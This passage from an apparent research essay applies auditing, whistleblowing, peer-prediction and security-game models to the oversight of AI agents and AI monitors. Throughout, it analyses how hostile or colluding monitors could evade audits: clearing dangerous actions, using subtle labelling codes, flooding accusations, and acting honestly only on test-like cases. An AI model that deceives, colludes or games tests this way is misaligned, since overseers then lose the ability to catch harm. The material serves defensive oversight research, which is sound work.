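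Let *p* be the chance that an accusation leads to intervention, *c* the monitor's loss if the accusation fails, and *S* the monitor's gain if the agent is stopped. The monitor accuses if *pS* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose *c* = 1, and *p* is 1/5 for a monitor that saw an offence and 1/3 for one that saw nothing. The first monitor accuses if *S* is at least 4, and the second if *S* is at least 2. If seeing an offence also raises *S* by 2, the increase offsets the higher threshold, and both kinds of monitor are equally likely to accuse.

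The cancelling is never complete in equilibrium, because if accusations were unrelated to offences, both monitors would expect the same support. But it becomes nearly complete as the penalty grows. A heavy penalty deters the agent unless intervention is rare, and when intervention is rare, very small differences in expected support matter. A monitor needs an *S* of 99 when *p* is 1% and 97 when *p* is 1.02%, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points in *p* is enough to cancel the same 2 points.

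Pei and Strulovici prove that, as the penalty becomes very large, accusations become almost uninformative and the probability of an offence approaches the auditor's threshold for intervening. If that threshold is 90%, the agent would offend almost 90% of the time. Two accusations hardly change the auditor's belief that an offence occurred, so the auditor will intervene only if that belief was already close to 90%. With a single monitor, the same increase in the penalty makes accusations highly informative and offences very rare, provided extreme grudges are uncommon enough.

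Adding monitors makes the result worse. Each monitor accuses more often as their number grows, so the damage comes from false accusations rather than from monitors leaving the work to each other. A small preference for honesty doesn't help much. If a monitor values reporting a real offence at a tenth of its loss from a failed accusation, the paper's formula implies that, with a 90% threshold, it is at most 1.14 times as likely to accuse after an offence as without one.

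### Separate charges and milder penalties

As a remedy, Pei and Strulovici favour judging each offence separately and intervening only if some specific offence is probable enough. The chance of intervention then rises by the same amount with each accusation. A second offence carries the same extra risk as the first, so the agent has no special reason to avoid a second one. As a result, what one monitor sees gives no information about what the other saw. As the penalty grows, accusations become highly informative and offences become rare, just as they do with one monitor.

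Judging charges separately can lead to verdicts that look unfair afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold for conviction is 50%, and a defendant is 99% likely to have committed one of two offences, with a probability of 49.5% for each. The judge must acquit this defendant but convict another who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence. An auditor would need to commit to this rule in advance to keep to it.

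If the auditor can't keep charges separate, a milder penalty may deter better than a severe one. Within a certain range of penalties, a single accusation sometimes leads to intervention, and a second raises the agent's risk of intervention by less than the first. An agent that offends then tends to offend in front of both monitors, so each monitor that sees an offence expects support from the other. Fewer agents offend, but those that do commit more offences. The right range depends on the agent's gain from an offence, which the auditor may not know.

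All this assumes that each monitor sees a different offence. Two monitors that read the same action will usually see the same thing, so the negative correlation would not arise. It could arise if a developer has one monitor read file changes and another read network traffic. A two-accusation rule would then work badly even with honest monitors. With the error rates from the start of this section, if only one monitor can see an agent's misbehaviour, that monitor accuses the agent 90% of the time, but both monitors accuse it only 4.5% of the time.

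The auditor in the model also conducts no audits. If it checked some accusations made by a single monitor, monitors would have less need for others to make the same accusation, especially if a monitor whose accusation was confirmed faced no penalty for being the only accuser.

### When other monitors' support decides what to investigate

Coordination can also fail when everyone has seen the same problem. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models hospitals in the UK's National Health Service, where public inquiries have repeatedly found that managers dismissed warnings. In the model, a whistleblower reports a problem to management. Investigating every report isn't worthwhile, so management acts only if the share of colleagues who support the report reaches a threshold *s*.

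Each colleague has a slightly different impression of how serious the problem is, and supports the report if it seems serious enough. In the model's equilibrium, the lowest severity at which a colleague does so is

θ* = [*k* + *h* + Δ*s*/(1 − *s*)] / *B*

*k* is the effort of supporting a report, *h* is the harm to colleagues whose testimony exposes their own conduct, and *B* is the benefit, per unit of severity, of supporting a report that management accepts. Δ is how much worse it is to support a report that is dismissed than to stay silent. The fraction appears because a colleague exactly at the cutoff considers every level of support equally likely, and so puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 1 − *s*.

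With *B* = 1, *k* = 1, *h* = 0 and Δ = 2, a threshold of 50% gives a cutoff of 3. Raising the threshold to 80% raises the cutoff to 9, so an auditor who demands broader agreement may hear only about very serious problems. At a threshold of 50%, a self-exposure harm of 4 raises the cutoff from 3 to 7. If that harm is large enough, nobody supports the report even though everyone believes it, and management takes the silence as evidence against the report.

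In this model, protecting the whistleblower leads to more reports but not to more investigations, because it doesn't change what colleagues risk. Ercole instead proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, like the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members. The inquiries inspired the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

An AI monitor that had cleared an agent's earlier actions could similarly expose its own errors by supporting another monitor's accusation against that agent. The auditor might recheck those clearances and penalise the monitor for what it missed. A developer could reduce this disincentive by waiving the penalty for a monitor that corrects its own clearance before an audit finds the error.

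Ercole also describes how poor records can make future reports less credible. When managers leave, their successors find files marked "unsubstantiated" that don't show whether anyone investigated. Suppose reports are genuine 80% of the time in a good reporting culture and 20% of the time in a bad one, and successors believe that half of all reports were investigated. Each such file then multiplies a successor's odds that the culture is good by (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 2/3. Five files lower the successor's belief in a good culture from 50% to 12%, even if nobody investigated any of them. An AI auditing team could avoid this by recording whether it dismissed each accusation after an audit or for lack of time.

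### Several critics in training

Agarwal and colleagues briefly consider adding more monitors, which they call critics, to their game between two AI systems. An answer gets a more thorough check when at least *k* critics flag it. The researchers expect better coverage but warn of free-riding, redundant escalation and cascades of false positives. They did not test the setup, but simple examples show how two of these problems could arise.

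Critics free-ride if they share the reward for a catch. The earlier monitor loses 1 for each action it reads and gains 50 for each catch, so it always reads when 3% of actions are dangerous. If two such critics both gain 50 when either makes a catch, each would rather leave the reading to the other. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each reads a third of the time, and 44% of actions go unread. With five critics, 60% go unread.

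Rewarding each critic only for its own catches would restore the incentive to read, but all five might then read and flag the same actions, which is one form of redundant escalation.

A cascade can start if critics see one another's accusations. Suppose a critic, like the heavily penalised monitor described earlier, accuses whenever its suspicion exceeds 1%. With the usual error rates, its suspicion after reading an action and finding nothing wrong is about 0.1%, so it clears the action. If it knows that another critic has already accused the action, its suspicion is 1.9%, and it joins the accusation even though it found nothing wrong itself. A third critic that understands this learns nothing from the second accusation and joins for the same reason, so the auditor could end up with ten accusations that contain only as much information as one.

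Collecting all the reports before any critic sees another's report would prevent this kind of cascade. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding flags that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising unnecessary ones, but acknowledge that it may be hard to tell which flags were informative.

### Scoring reports against one another

Peer prediction rewards a report according to how it compares with other reports, so it needs no audits. The simplest version gives two monitors a reward of 1 each when they agree. This works badly when danger is rare. When a monitor sees signs of danger, the action is still only 15% likely to be dangerous, and an equally accurate, honest monitor has only an 18% chance of accusing it. The first monitor's expected reward is therefore 0.18 for accusing and 0.82 for clearing, so it clears the action. Two monitors that always clear agree every time, so they get a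 higher average reward than two honest monitors, which agree 90% of the time.

Always giving the same answer is called an uninformative equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the original form of peer prediction has untruthful equilibria that often pay more than honesty. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), participants who are paid simply for agreeing will usually drift towards an uninformative consensus.

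A better rule subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) studies one such rule, which pays 1 if two reports on the same task match and subtracts 1 if a report matches the other participant's report on a different task. Monitors that clear every action now earn 1 − 1 = 0. On average in the example, honest monitors earn about 0.014 per action, and a monitor that sees signs of danger earns 0.12 by accusing and loses 0.12 by clearing.

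Uninformative reporting remains an equilibrium, but it earns a lower reward than honest reporting. Monitors could also agree to swap the two labels, accusing whatever looks safe and clearing whatever looks dangerous. Their reports would match as often as honest ones and earn the same reward. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, for a large class of schemes that don't rely on knowing in advance how likely each observation is, at least one such relabelling always earns at least as much as honest reporting. A few audits would expose a complete swap, but monitors might also agree on a subtler code, such as clearing all dangerous actions of one kind.

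*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after seeing model B's answer. Model B's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If all these models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

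In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to train it back towards honesty. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

The scores are less dependable in other settings. Depending on the pairing of experts and participants, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. Average scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics but at −0.56 in general knowledge. The answers were also 300 to 1,000 words long, which gives an expert far more to compare than a bare accusation or clearance would.

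The theorems also do not cover deception by several models together. In a test with four participants, the expert penalised deceptive models when they were a minority but rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. A smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. This is a serious weakness if all the monitors were trained similarly, because they might then share an aim as well as errors. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains that, when all participants may collude, no payment scheme of this kind can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do.

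Audits could help to break up such agreements, but *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) found that combining them with peer prediction may not reduce the number of checks needed. The paper compares schemes that check a random share of tasks and score the rest by peer prediction with a simpler scheme that uses only the random checks. For the peer-prediction methods it examines, the combined schemes need at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium as the simpler scheme needs to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do.

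*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) treats this finding as specific to its model and proposes measuring each peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks an auditor would need to check to get the same result. By that measure, peer prediction could still save an auditor a lot of checking if the monitors did not collude.

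## How to divide a limited audit budget

Even with a large panel of monitors, the auditor has to decide which actions humans should check. In the running example, the auditor has 50 audits for a day on which a single monitor flags 49 actions as dangerous and clears the other 951. If the monitor is honest, 9 of the flagged actions are dangerous and it has missed one. If it is hostile, all 49 flagged actions are harmless and the 10 dangerous ones are among those it cleared.

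### Reserve audits

The auditor can check only the monitor's accusations, or ignore its reports and audit actions at random. A compromise is to reserve some audits for randomly chosen actions that the monitor cleared, and use the rest to check accusations.

| Audit rule | Dangerous actions found if the monitor is honest | Found if it is hostile | Chance of an audit for each cleared action | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
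|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 49 accusations | 9 | 0 | 0 | no loss is enough |
| 40 accusations, 10 clearances | 7.4 | 0.11 | 1.05% | 94 |
| 25 accusations, 25 clearances | 4.6 | 0.26 | 2.6% | 37 |
| 50 actions at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 19 |

The last column covers a dangerous action that the monitor clears on purpose. With ten reserve audits, such an action escapes 941 times out of 951, so the attempt is worthwhile unless the loss from exposure is at least about 94 times the gain from success.

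A rule's worst-case guarantee is the average number of dangerous actions it will catch, whatever the monitor's aims are. Random sampling guarantees 0.5 a day. No rule that relies on the monitor's reports can guarantee more, because the monitor can make dangerous actions equally common among those it accuses and those it clears. Auditing only the accused actions guarantees no catches, because a hostile monitor can clear the dangerous actions it wants to protect, and these are never audited.

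If only the expected number of catches matters, splitting the budget is never the best choice. Moving one audit from the accusations to the clearances loses about 0.18 catches if the monitor is honest and gains about 0.01 if it is hostile. These amounts are the same for the first audit moved as for the twentieth. The auditor should therefore use every audit on accusations when the chance that the monitor is honest is above 5.4%, the point at which following accusations starts to beat random sampling.

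A reserve needs a different justification, possibly that a hostile monitor would protect actions far worse than the ordinary dangerous ones. For an auditor who is 90% sure that the monitor is honest, moving an audit to the clearances is worthwhile only if each protected action does more than about 156 times as much harm as an ordinary dangerous one. That ratio is high but not absurd if the ordinary dangers are careless file deletions and the protected action is the theft of a model's weights.

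The other possibility is deterrence, but ten audits spread over 951 actions are too few to deter unless the penalty is enormous. Concentrating the audits helps. Suppose only 40 of the cleared actions could do severe harm. If the auditor checks ten of those at random, each has a 25% chance of being audited, so a penalty of three times the gain is enough to deter. The auditor would have to identify the 40 actions without the monitor's help, since a hostile monitor would leave out its own.

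Reserve audits also provide the auditor's only direct evidence about clearances, but they do so slowly. If a hostile monitor accuses nine dangerous actions and hides the tenth, ten reserve audits find the hidden action about once in 95 days, and the auditor then has to work out whether an honest monitor could have overlooked it.

### A rate just beyond the budget

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's whistleblowing model, there is a different reason to audit clearances, to protect a monitor that the agent has threatened. If each intervention starts with an audit, the 5.2% intervention rate after clearances in their main example requires about 52 audits a day.

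In the model, a shortfall of two audits is enough to make the agent misbehave every time. If the auditor checks 5% of clearances and still checks 50% of accusations, the agent gains 5 from misconduct and loses only about 4.8 on average by silencing the monitor. The auditor would then see only clearances.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor never makes mistakes. If it raises 40 false alarms a day when the agent behaves well, half of those also need audits, and the total rises to about 70.

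The auditor could get back under the limit by leaving 31 of the 1,000 actions out of the scheme, but only if the agent can't tell which ones. A slightly heavier penalty would be safer. If a guilty agent lost 12 instead of 10 from an intervention, and nothing else changed, the necessary rate would fall just below 5%. All these payoffs are guesses for any real system, so an auditor whose budget only just covers the calculated rate should assume the budget is too small.

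### Checking fewer claims than there are prizes

Economists have studied how best to use a fixed number of checks when the people reporting have a stake in the outcome. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider a principal who has several identical objects to give away, such as work permits. Each applicant wants one, and only the applicant knows how much the principal would gain by giving it to them. The principal can't charge for the permits and has fewer checks than permits. A check reveals the truth, and an applicant caught lying gets nothing.

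Their central condition compares an honest applicant with a liar. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a claim of value *t* wins a permit, *A*(*t*) the chance that the principal checks it, and φ the chance of winning with the least favoured claim. A liar who claims *t* wins only by escaping the check, which happens with probability *P*(*t*) − *A*(*t*). Honesty is therefore safe if

*A*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t*) − φ

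The chance that a claim succeeds without being checked must not exceed the weakest claim's chance of success. So a claim that raises the applicant's chances 40 percentage points above the weakest claim's needs to be checked 40% of the time.

The best rule uses two cutoffs and a lottery. With *m* permits and *k* checks, an applicant above the higher cutoff wins if their claim is among the *m* highest. An applicant between the cutoffs wins only if their claim is among the *k* highest. The principal checks *k* of these winners at random and distributes any remaining permits by lottery among those who haven't won. The lottery gives applicants with low values a reason to tell the truth, so the principal needs fewer checks to keep applicants honest.

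Erlanson and Kleiner work through a case with three applicants, two permits and one check, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Their formulas give cutoffs of about 0.35 and 0.45. A claim of 1 always wins a permit and faces a check 65% of the time. A claim of 0.4 wins 51% of the time and faces a check 16% of the time. Claims below 0.35 win 35% of the time, and the principal never checks them. The average total value is 1.223, compared with 1 for handing out the permits at random and 1.25 for a principal who knows every value, so a single check achieves almost 90% of the gain from full knowledge.

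The applicants here report on themselves, and each knows only his or her own value. This matters because an applicant with a low value who knew that both rivals had claims above 0.45 would gain nothing by being honest, but could make a very high claim and win whenever the single check fell on the other winner. A monitor that reports on all 1,000 actions has this kind of knowledge every day, because it sees the whole list before it sends anything. The rule would fit better if each of many monitors watched one agent, wanted only to have that agent stopped, and knew nothing about the other reports.

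The lottery is harder to transfer because every permit in the model has value to the principal no matter who receives it, whereas stopping a harmless action at random usually does some damage.

The condition on unchecked claims carries over more easily. Suppose a malicious monitor gains when the auditor stops an action and loses only that gain if exposed. The auditor should then stop actions after unaudited accusations no more often than after clearances. With 60 accusations and 50 audits, the auditor would have to leave ten accusations without a response, unless it can penalize false ones.

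### Deciding one report at a time

An auditor may not be able to wait for the full list. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) extends the problem to applicants who arrive one by one and need an immediate answer.

Taori finds that two policies are optimal as long as objects outnumber the remaining checks. The principal can give an object to the next applicant unchecked and save the check, or check the applicant if the claim exceeds a threshold and refuse otherwise. Any random mixture of the two is also optimal. Once the numbers are equal, checking high claims is strictly better because saving a check no longer has any value.

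The case with three applicants, two permits and one check shows why. If the principal gives away the first permit without a check, that permit yields 0.5 on average. The remaining permit and check are worth 0.625 with two applicants left, so the total is 1.125. The total is the same if the principal instead checks the first applicant whenever the claim exceeds 0.5.

That is well below the 1.223 available when all three apply at once. Deciding one at a time loses about 44% of what the check could have added. An auditor who can safely hold accused actions until the end of the day and compare all the accusations should get more out of the same budget. Holding actions is often impractical when the agent's later work depends on them.

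### When the evidence itself is poor

Those results assume that the reporter knows the truth. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, study the case where someone else controls how much the reporter can learn. In their model, the principal can check as often as it likes, but each check has a cost.

In one example, a funding agency can give a grant to a researcher or keep the money, which is worth 0.4 to the agency. The project's value is between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. The researcher has private evidence about that value and always wants the grant. Verifying the evidence costs 0.08.

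If every value is equally likely and the researcher knows the exact one, the agency does best to check claims of at least 0.48 and refuse the rest. It then gains 0.135 on average over keeping the money, compared with 0.1 from giving the grant without asking. But if the researcher's evidence is worthless, he or she knows only the average value, 0.5. The agency would then pay 0.08 to verify a claim of 0.5 and gain only 0.02, while giving the grant without asking would still gain 0.1.

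Chen and colleagues show that when an agency knows only the average value, the robust rule depends on whether that average exceeds the value of keeping the money. If it does, the agency should give the grant without a check. If the average is lower, the agency should check only claims that exceed the value of keeping the money by at least the cost of a check. With several candidates, the robust rule gives the grant to the one with the highest expected value and ignores the reports.

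Evidence can also be designed to favour the researcher at the agency's expense. Suppose keeping the money is worth 0.6, and someone who favours the researcher arranges for every project worth more than 0.36 to produce the same evidence. Those projects are worth 0.68 on average, exactly the value of keeping the money plus the cost of a check. The agency is therefore just willing to check and pay, so the researcher gets the grant 64% of the time instead of 32%, and the agency's average gain falls from 0.051 to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a single candidate, the information that is best for the candidate is always among the worst for the principal.

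In this model, candidates report their own evidence, and a check confirms what that evidence was without revealing the project's true value. An audit that only confirms that a monitor described its evidence correctly would have the same weakness, because the monitor could keep its evidence vague by not looking closely. The audits in the running example avoid this problem by examining the action itself, but they take longer.

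The robust rule suggests how to improve on random sampling without trusting the monitor. Suppose the auditor knows from past audits that 100 of the day's actions change access permissions, and that these include 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. Using all 50 audits on these 100 actions finds 2.5 dangerous ones on average, whatever the monitor reports. This guarantee is five times that of random sampling, but it holds only until the agent moves its misconduct to other kinds of action. Chen and colleagues' model also assumes fixed averages, since its candidates can't change their worth.

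### Preparing for the worst equilibrium

An audit rule may have several equilibria, and an auditor who calculates its value from the best one may overestimate what it will achieve. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* considers applicants for benefits or credit who report their own circumstances, and designs audits on the assumption that they will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor.

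In the paper's example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie. If the auditor checks high claims at rate *p*, an applicant who qualifies for the lower payment expects 2 − 4*p* from lying and 1 from honesty. These are equal at the critical rate of 25%, where in the worst equilibrium all such applicants lie and the auditor's payoff per applicant is 0.25. At any rate slightly above 25%, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is almost 1.875.

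There is therefore no exact best rate, because any rate above the threshold can be improved by moving closer to it. Von Stengel's analysis of announced inspections assumes that a party complies when it is indifferent, as it is exactly at the threshold. Under the more pessimistic assumption that it does not comply, auditing slightly too much is far safer than auditing slightly too little, since a rate of 26% gives up almost nothing while a rate of 24% loses nearly everything.

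With more than two kinds of claim, the audit rate should be higher for claims that would gain a liar more. If payments are 1, 2 and 3 and a liar who is caught loses 4, making everyone honest requires auditing just over 25% of the middle claims and just over 50% of the highest. The lowest claim needs no audits, because nobody gains by making it falsely. It may be best to let applicants with the lowest entitlements keep lying if deterring them would take more audits than it is worth.

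This policy is non-adaptive because the auditor fixes the rates in advance. An adaptive auditor instead commits to a rule that sets the rates according to how many people made each claim. The auditor can then threaten, for instance, to audit everyone if the claims don't match the expected pattern. But the paper proves that adapting doesn't help the auditor if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments do. A fine equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee satisfies this condition.

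The proof relies on a very large number of applicants, none of whom can change the overall pattern alone. A single monitor that writes every report can change the pattern at will, and could trigger the threat to use up the auditor's time.

When the audit budget is limited, it matters more which equilibrium applicants settle into. The paper's full version finds a threshold below which no rule can exclude the possibility that everyone makes the highest claim. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the threshold is 250 audits. If everyone were honest, only 500 people would make the high claim, and 125 audits would reach the 25% rate. But if all 1,000 make the high claim, 125 audits cover only one in eight of them, and lying is profitable. An auditor with 150 audits might therefore see honest claims for years and then widespread lying, with no change in the rules.

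Accusations can behave the same way. Suppose 1,000 monitors each watch one action. A monitor gains 1 if the auditor stops the action it watches, but loses 9 if an audit exposes a false accusation. The auditor has 50 audits a day and stops every accused action unless an audit clears it. If only the 10 monitors that see danger accuse, the auditor can check every accusation and would catch a false one. If all 1,000 accuse, each has a 5% chance of being audited, and a false accusation earns 0.5 on average. Honest reporting and a flood of accusations are therefore both equilibria. A limit of 499 accusations a day would remove the flood, because the auditor could then always check more than 10% of them, and at that rate a false accusation loses on average. This is a stronger reason for a limit than the congestion from extra accusations.

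The theory also transfers less well because applicants always want to appear more deserving, so the auditor knows which claims to suspect. A monitor of unknown type could gain by lying in either direction, since a malicious monitor gains from accusations and a hostile one from clearances. The auditor therefore has to keep some audits for both kinds of report.

The paper's budget also applies only on average, but a human team usually can't exceed its limit on busy days. If each of 1,000 daily actions independently had a 5% chance of being audited, the total would exceed 50 on almost half of all days. Choosing exactly 50 actions at random avoids this when all actions have the same audit rate, but when accusations and clearances have different rates, the number of audits needed varies with the number of accusations.

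The paper offers a method for auditors who don't know how common each kind of applicant is. The method learns good audit rates over many rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed rates shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of applicants changes from round to round. But the auditor has to observe its full payoff after each round, including the harm from lies it missed. Someone who audits 5% of an agent's actions usually learns about that harm late, if at all.

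### Warning the suspect

An auditor can also get more deterrence from the same audits by telling the suspect something about them. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, model a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. They call the model a signaling audit game:

1. An employee asks to open a record, and an automatic rule raises an alert, for instance because the employee and the patient share a surname.
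2. The system either shows a warning that the hospital may investigate the access, or shows nothing.
3. An employee who sees the warning can withdraw. Without a warning, the record simply opens.
4. At the end of the day, the auditor checks some of the accesses.

The auditor commits in advance to how often each alert leads to a warning and how often to audit warned and unwarned accesses. In the study's model of alerts about shared surnames, an intruder gains 400 from an unaudited access and loses 2,000 from one the hospital investigates. The hospital gains 100 from catching an intruder and loses 400 from missing one.

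Suppose the budget allows audits of 10% of such accesses. Deterring the intruder would require auditing 16.7%, so without warnings the intruder goes ahead, and the hospital loses 350 on average. If the system instead warns in 60% of cases and the auditor audits only those, a warned access has a one-in-six chance of an audit, which is just enough to make the intruder withdraw. In the other 40% of cases, the intruder goes ahead with no risk of an audit. The hospital's average loss falls to 160, with no additional audits.

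Yan and colleagues prove that leaving every unwarned access unaudited is optimal under a condition on the payoffs that they expect to hold often in practice, as long as warnings aren't too burdensome. They also prove that the best scheme audits each type of alert at the same overall rate as a scheme without warnings, so the whole improvement comes from what the intruder learns from the warning.

Warnings also discourage people with legitimate reasons to proceed. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which supplied the data, users who saw a warning withdrew 18.6% of the time. If discouraging legitimate users does enough damage, the best scheme sends no warnings.

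An intruder could also withdraw after each warning and try again until none appeared. Yan and colleagues therefore reserve 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate people who do this. The system is also vulnerable to attacks late in the day, when it predicts few further alerts and may have used up its audits. To use the budget more slowly, once alerts become rare the method keeps its estimate of remaining alerts at the level from when the last one arrived.

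The test used records of 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days in 2017. The records produced about 460 alerts a day, of seven types, and the auditor had a budget of 30, 50 or 70 audits. For each of 15 test days, the method estimated future alerts from the previous 41 working days. The table gives the improvement in the auditor's expected payoff over the same game without warnings. "Cost" in the headings means the auditor's loss for each legitimate user who withdraws.

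| Audits a day | Warning cost of 1, 1% held back | Warning cost of 10, 5% held back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

Yan and colleagues used real alerts in this test, but they calculated the payoffs from a model with one hypothetical attacker who always responds perfectly, using values based on one expert's advice. The percentages therefore show how much warnings could help if employees behaved as the model assumes. The test didn't measure whether fewer employees looked at records improperly.

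An AI agent might respond to such warnings more consistently than hospital staff do, but it could also exploit them. In the optimal scheme, the absence of a warning reliably means that no audit will follow. An agent running as many separate copies could let each one try once, and the auditor would have to recognise them as the same suspect. The alerts also come from fixed rules rather than from a monitor with its own aims. A hostile monitor in charge of alerts would raise none for the actions it wanted to protect, so the game would never include those actions. Warnings can help the budget for accusations cover more cases, but they can't replace reserve audits.

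### Security games for AI oversight

Stackelberg security games can model how to divide a budget between different kinds of work. In these games, a defender commits to a plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker then chooses one of them. Airport police in Los Angeles, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used these games to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues propose using them for AI oversight, which they present as a research agenda rather than a result.

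They suggest that developers could use the games to decide which human feedback to recheck before training on it, since an attacker may have corrupted a small part of it. Developers could also use the games to assign reviewers to different fields when testing a model before release, or to decide which of several models to trust with which tasks.

In the second application, Kim and colleagues point out that a model may make more mistakes in coding but do more harm when it fails in medicine. Suppose an undetected failure does 4 units of harm in coding and 10 in medicine, and the developer has enough reviewers to cover one field completely. If failures occur at random, in 5% of coding tasks and 1% of an equal number of medical tasks, the expected harm without review is 0.2 per coding task and 0.1 per medical task, so the developer should assign all the reviewers to coding.

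An attacker who noticed this would cause a failure in medicine and do 10 units of harm. The defender should therefore make both fields equally attractive to the attacker. If reviewers cover a share *x* of medical tasks and 1 − *x* of coding tasks, the attacker expects to do 10(1 − *x*) units of harm in medicine and 4*x* in coding. These are equal, at about 2.9 units, when *x* is about 71%.

This plan depends on accurate estimates of harm. If a medical failure actually does 20 units of harm, the attacker can expect to do 5.7 units under this plan, whereas 83% coverage of medicine would have limited the expected harm to 3.3. Kim and colleagues list measuring such payoffs as an open problem, and want the measurements to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. They also don't yet know how to represent tasks that combine several steps and tools, or how to estimate an attacker's behaviour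 from limited records of past attacks.

They defend the commitment assumption on practical grounds. An attacker probably can't observe the whole audit plan but may learn parts of it, such as which contributors the developer tends to recheck. A plan that works against an attacker who knows the whole plan should also work against one who knows less.

The proposal allows weaker language models to serve as reviewers alongside people. It leaves open how to handle their different error patterns, but counts the models among the defender's resources. The game would have to include a reviewer with its own aims as another player, one that could report a field as safe to draw human reviewers away from it.

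## What the models assume about AI systems and human auditors

The exact audit rates in the earlier examples depend on payoffs chosen for illustration and on players who respond to those payoffs as well as they can. An auditor of real AI systems can't count on either assumption. The table lists seven assumptions and, for each, results that depend on it.

| Assumption | Results that need it | What happens without it |
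|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the payoffs | Audit rates that just deter an agent or protect a monitor | A small error can turn full deterrence into none |
| Players give their best responses | Equilibrium rates of violation and checking, the penalty paradox | Behaviour may lag, go in circles or ignore the incentives |
| The auditor can commit | Deterrence by an announced rate, interventions after clearances | Audits dwindle and violations return |
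| Audits reveal the truth | A few audits make accusations credible | The necessary rate rises, sometimes beyond 100% |
| Penalties matter to the monitor | Honest reports under fines, rewards or loss of trust | Audits can catch lies but not deter them |
| Cases are independent | Estimates from past audits, the value of a second monitor | A clean record may reveal very little |
| Harm averages out | Comparisons by average loss or average catches | Two rules with the same average can differ in their disasters |

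### What a payoff is for a trained model

A trained model may never weigh its payoffs, unlike a passenger who compares the fare with the fine before deciding whether to buy a ticket. In Agarwal and colleagues' sense of incentives, a monitor's payoff of 1 for a catch describes only the direction in which training pushes it. That push stops once training ends and the weights are fixed. If a developer then doubles the penalty for false accusations, the change has no effect until the monitor trains on the new penalty or receives it in its instructions.

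Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, objects that classical game theory assumes all players have the same psychology of beliefs and desires, an assumption that does not carry over to interactions between humans and AI. Hila also doubts that Nash equilibria (the kind of equilibrium used throughout) have much bearing on real choices, and prefers evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads through a population if it does better than average.

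This objection is weaker against models of trained monitors than it seems, because selection can produce strategic behaviour without planning. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a monitor that reports honestly only on cases that look like tests, and the rest produce honest monitors that make ordinary mistakes. The developer deploys only monitors that pass a test, which the first kind always passes and the honest kind passes 20% of the time. About 4.8% of deployed monitors are then of the first kind. With a harder test that only 5% of honest monitors pass, the share rises to 17%.

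The developer faces much the same problem as if these monitors had planned to deceive, although none of them did. The strategic pressure comes from the process that produced and selected the monitor, and a developer who examines only the finished monitor may learn little about that process.

### Payoffs that vary or are unknown

In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the agent's gain from misbehaving can differ between prompts and change during training, so a single estimate of the gain would hide this variation. Suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation in 99% of situations and 10 in the remaining 1%, and loses 9 if an audit catches it. An announced audit rate of 10.1% deters the agent when the gain is 1, but deterring it when the gain is 10 would take a rate of 10/19, or about 53%. At the 10.1% rate, the agent commits about ten violations in 1,000 actions, and the auditor finds about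 one. The agent seems to the auditor to lapse only occasionally, although it commits a violation every time the gain is large.

Developers may find it hard even to list an agent's aims beforehand. For example, an agent that breaks into another computer system during a security test might be trying to steal the answers, or only to find out how the test is scored. A developer who had considered only the first aim would use the wrong payoffs in the model if the agent had the second.

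Some results don't depend on knowing the payoffs. Random sampling finds the same share of dangerous actions whatever anyone gains from them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive a lower bound on misconduct by raising both intervention rates in proportion. This bound also holds when the payoffs are unknown, provided that agents and monitors have had time to adapt.

### Learning instead of best responses

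In an equilibrium, players have already found their best responses. Training may never settle there, as noted earlier, and Agarwal and colleagues add that their mixed equilibrium may not be achievable with any set of weights. For instance, a network might be unable to treat two prompts differently because it represents them identically.

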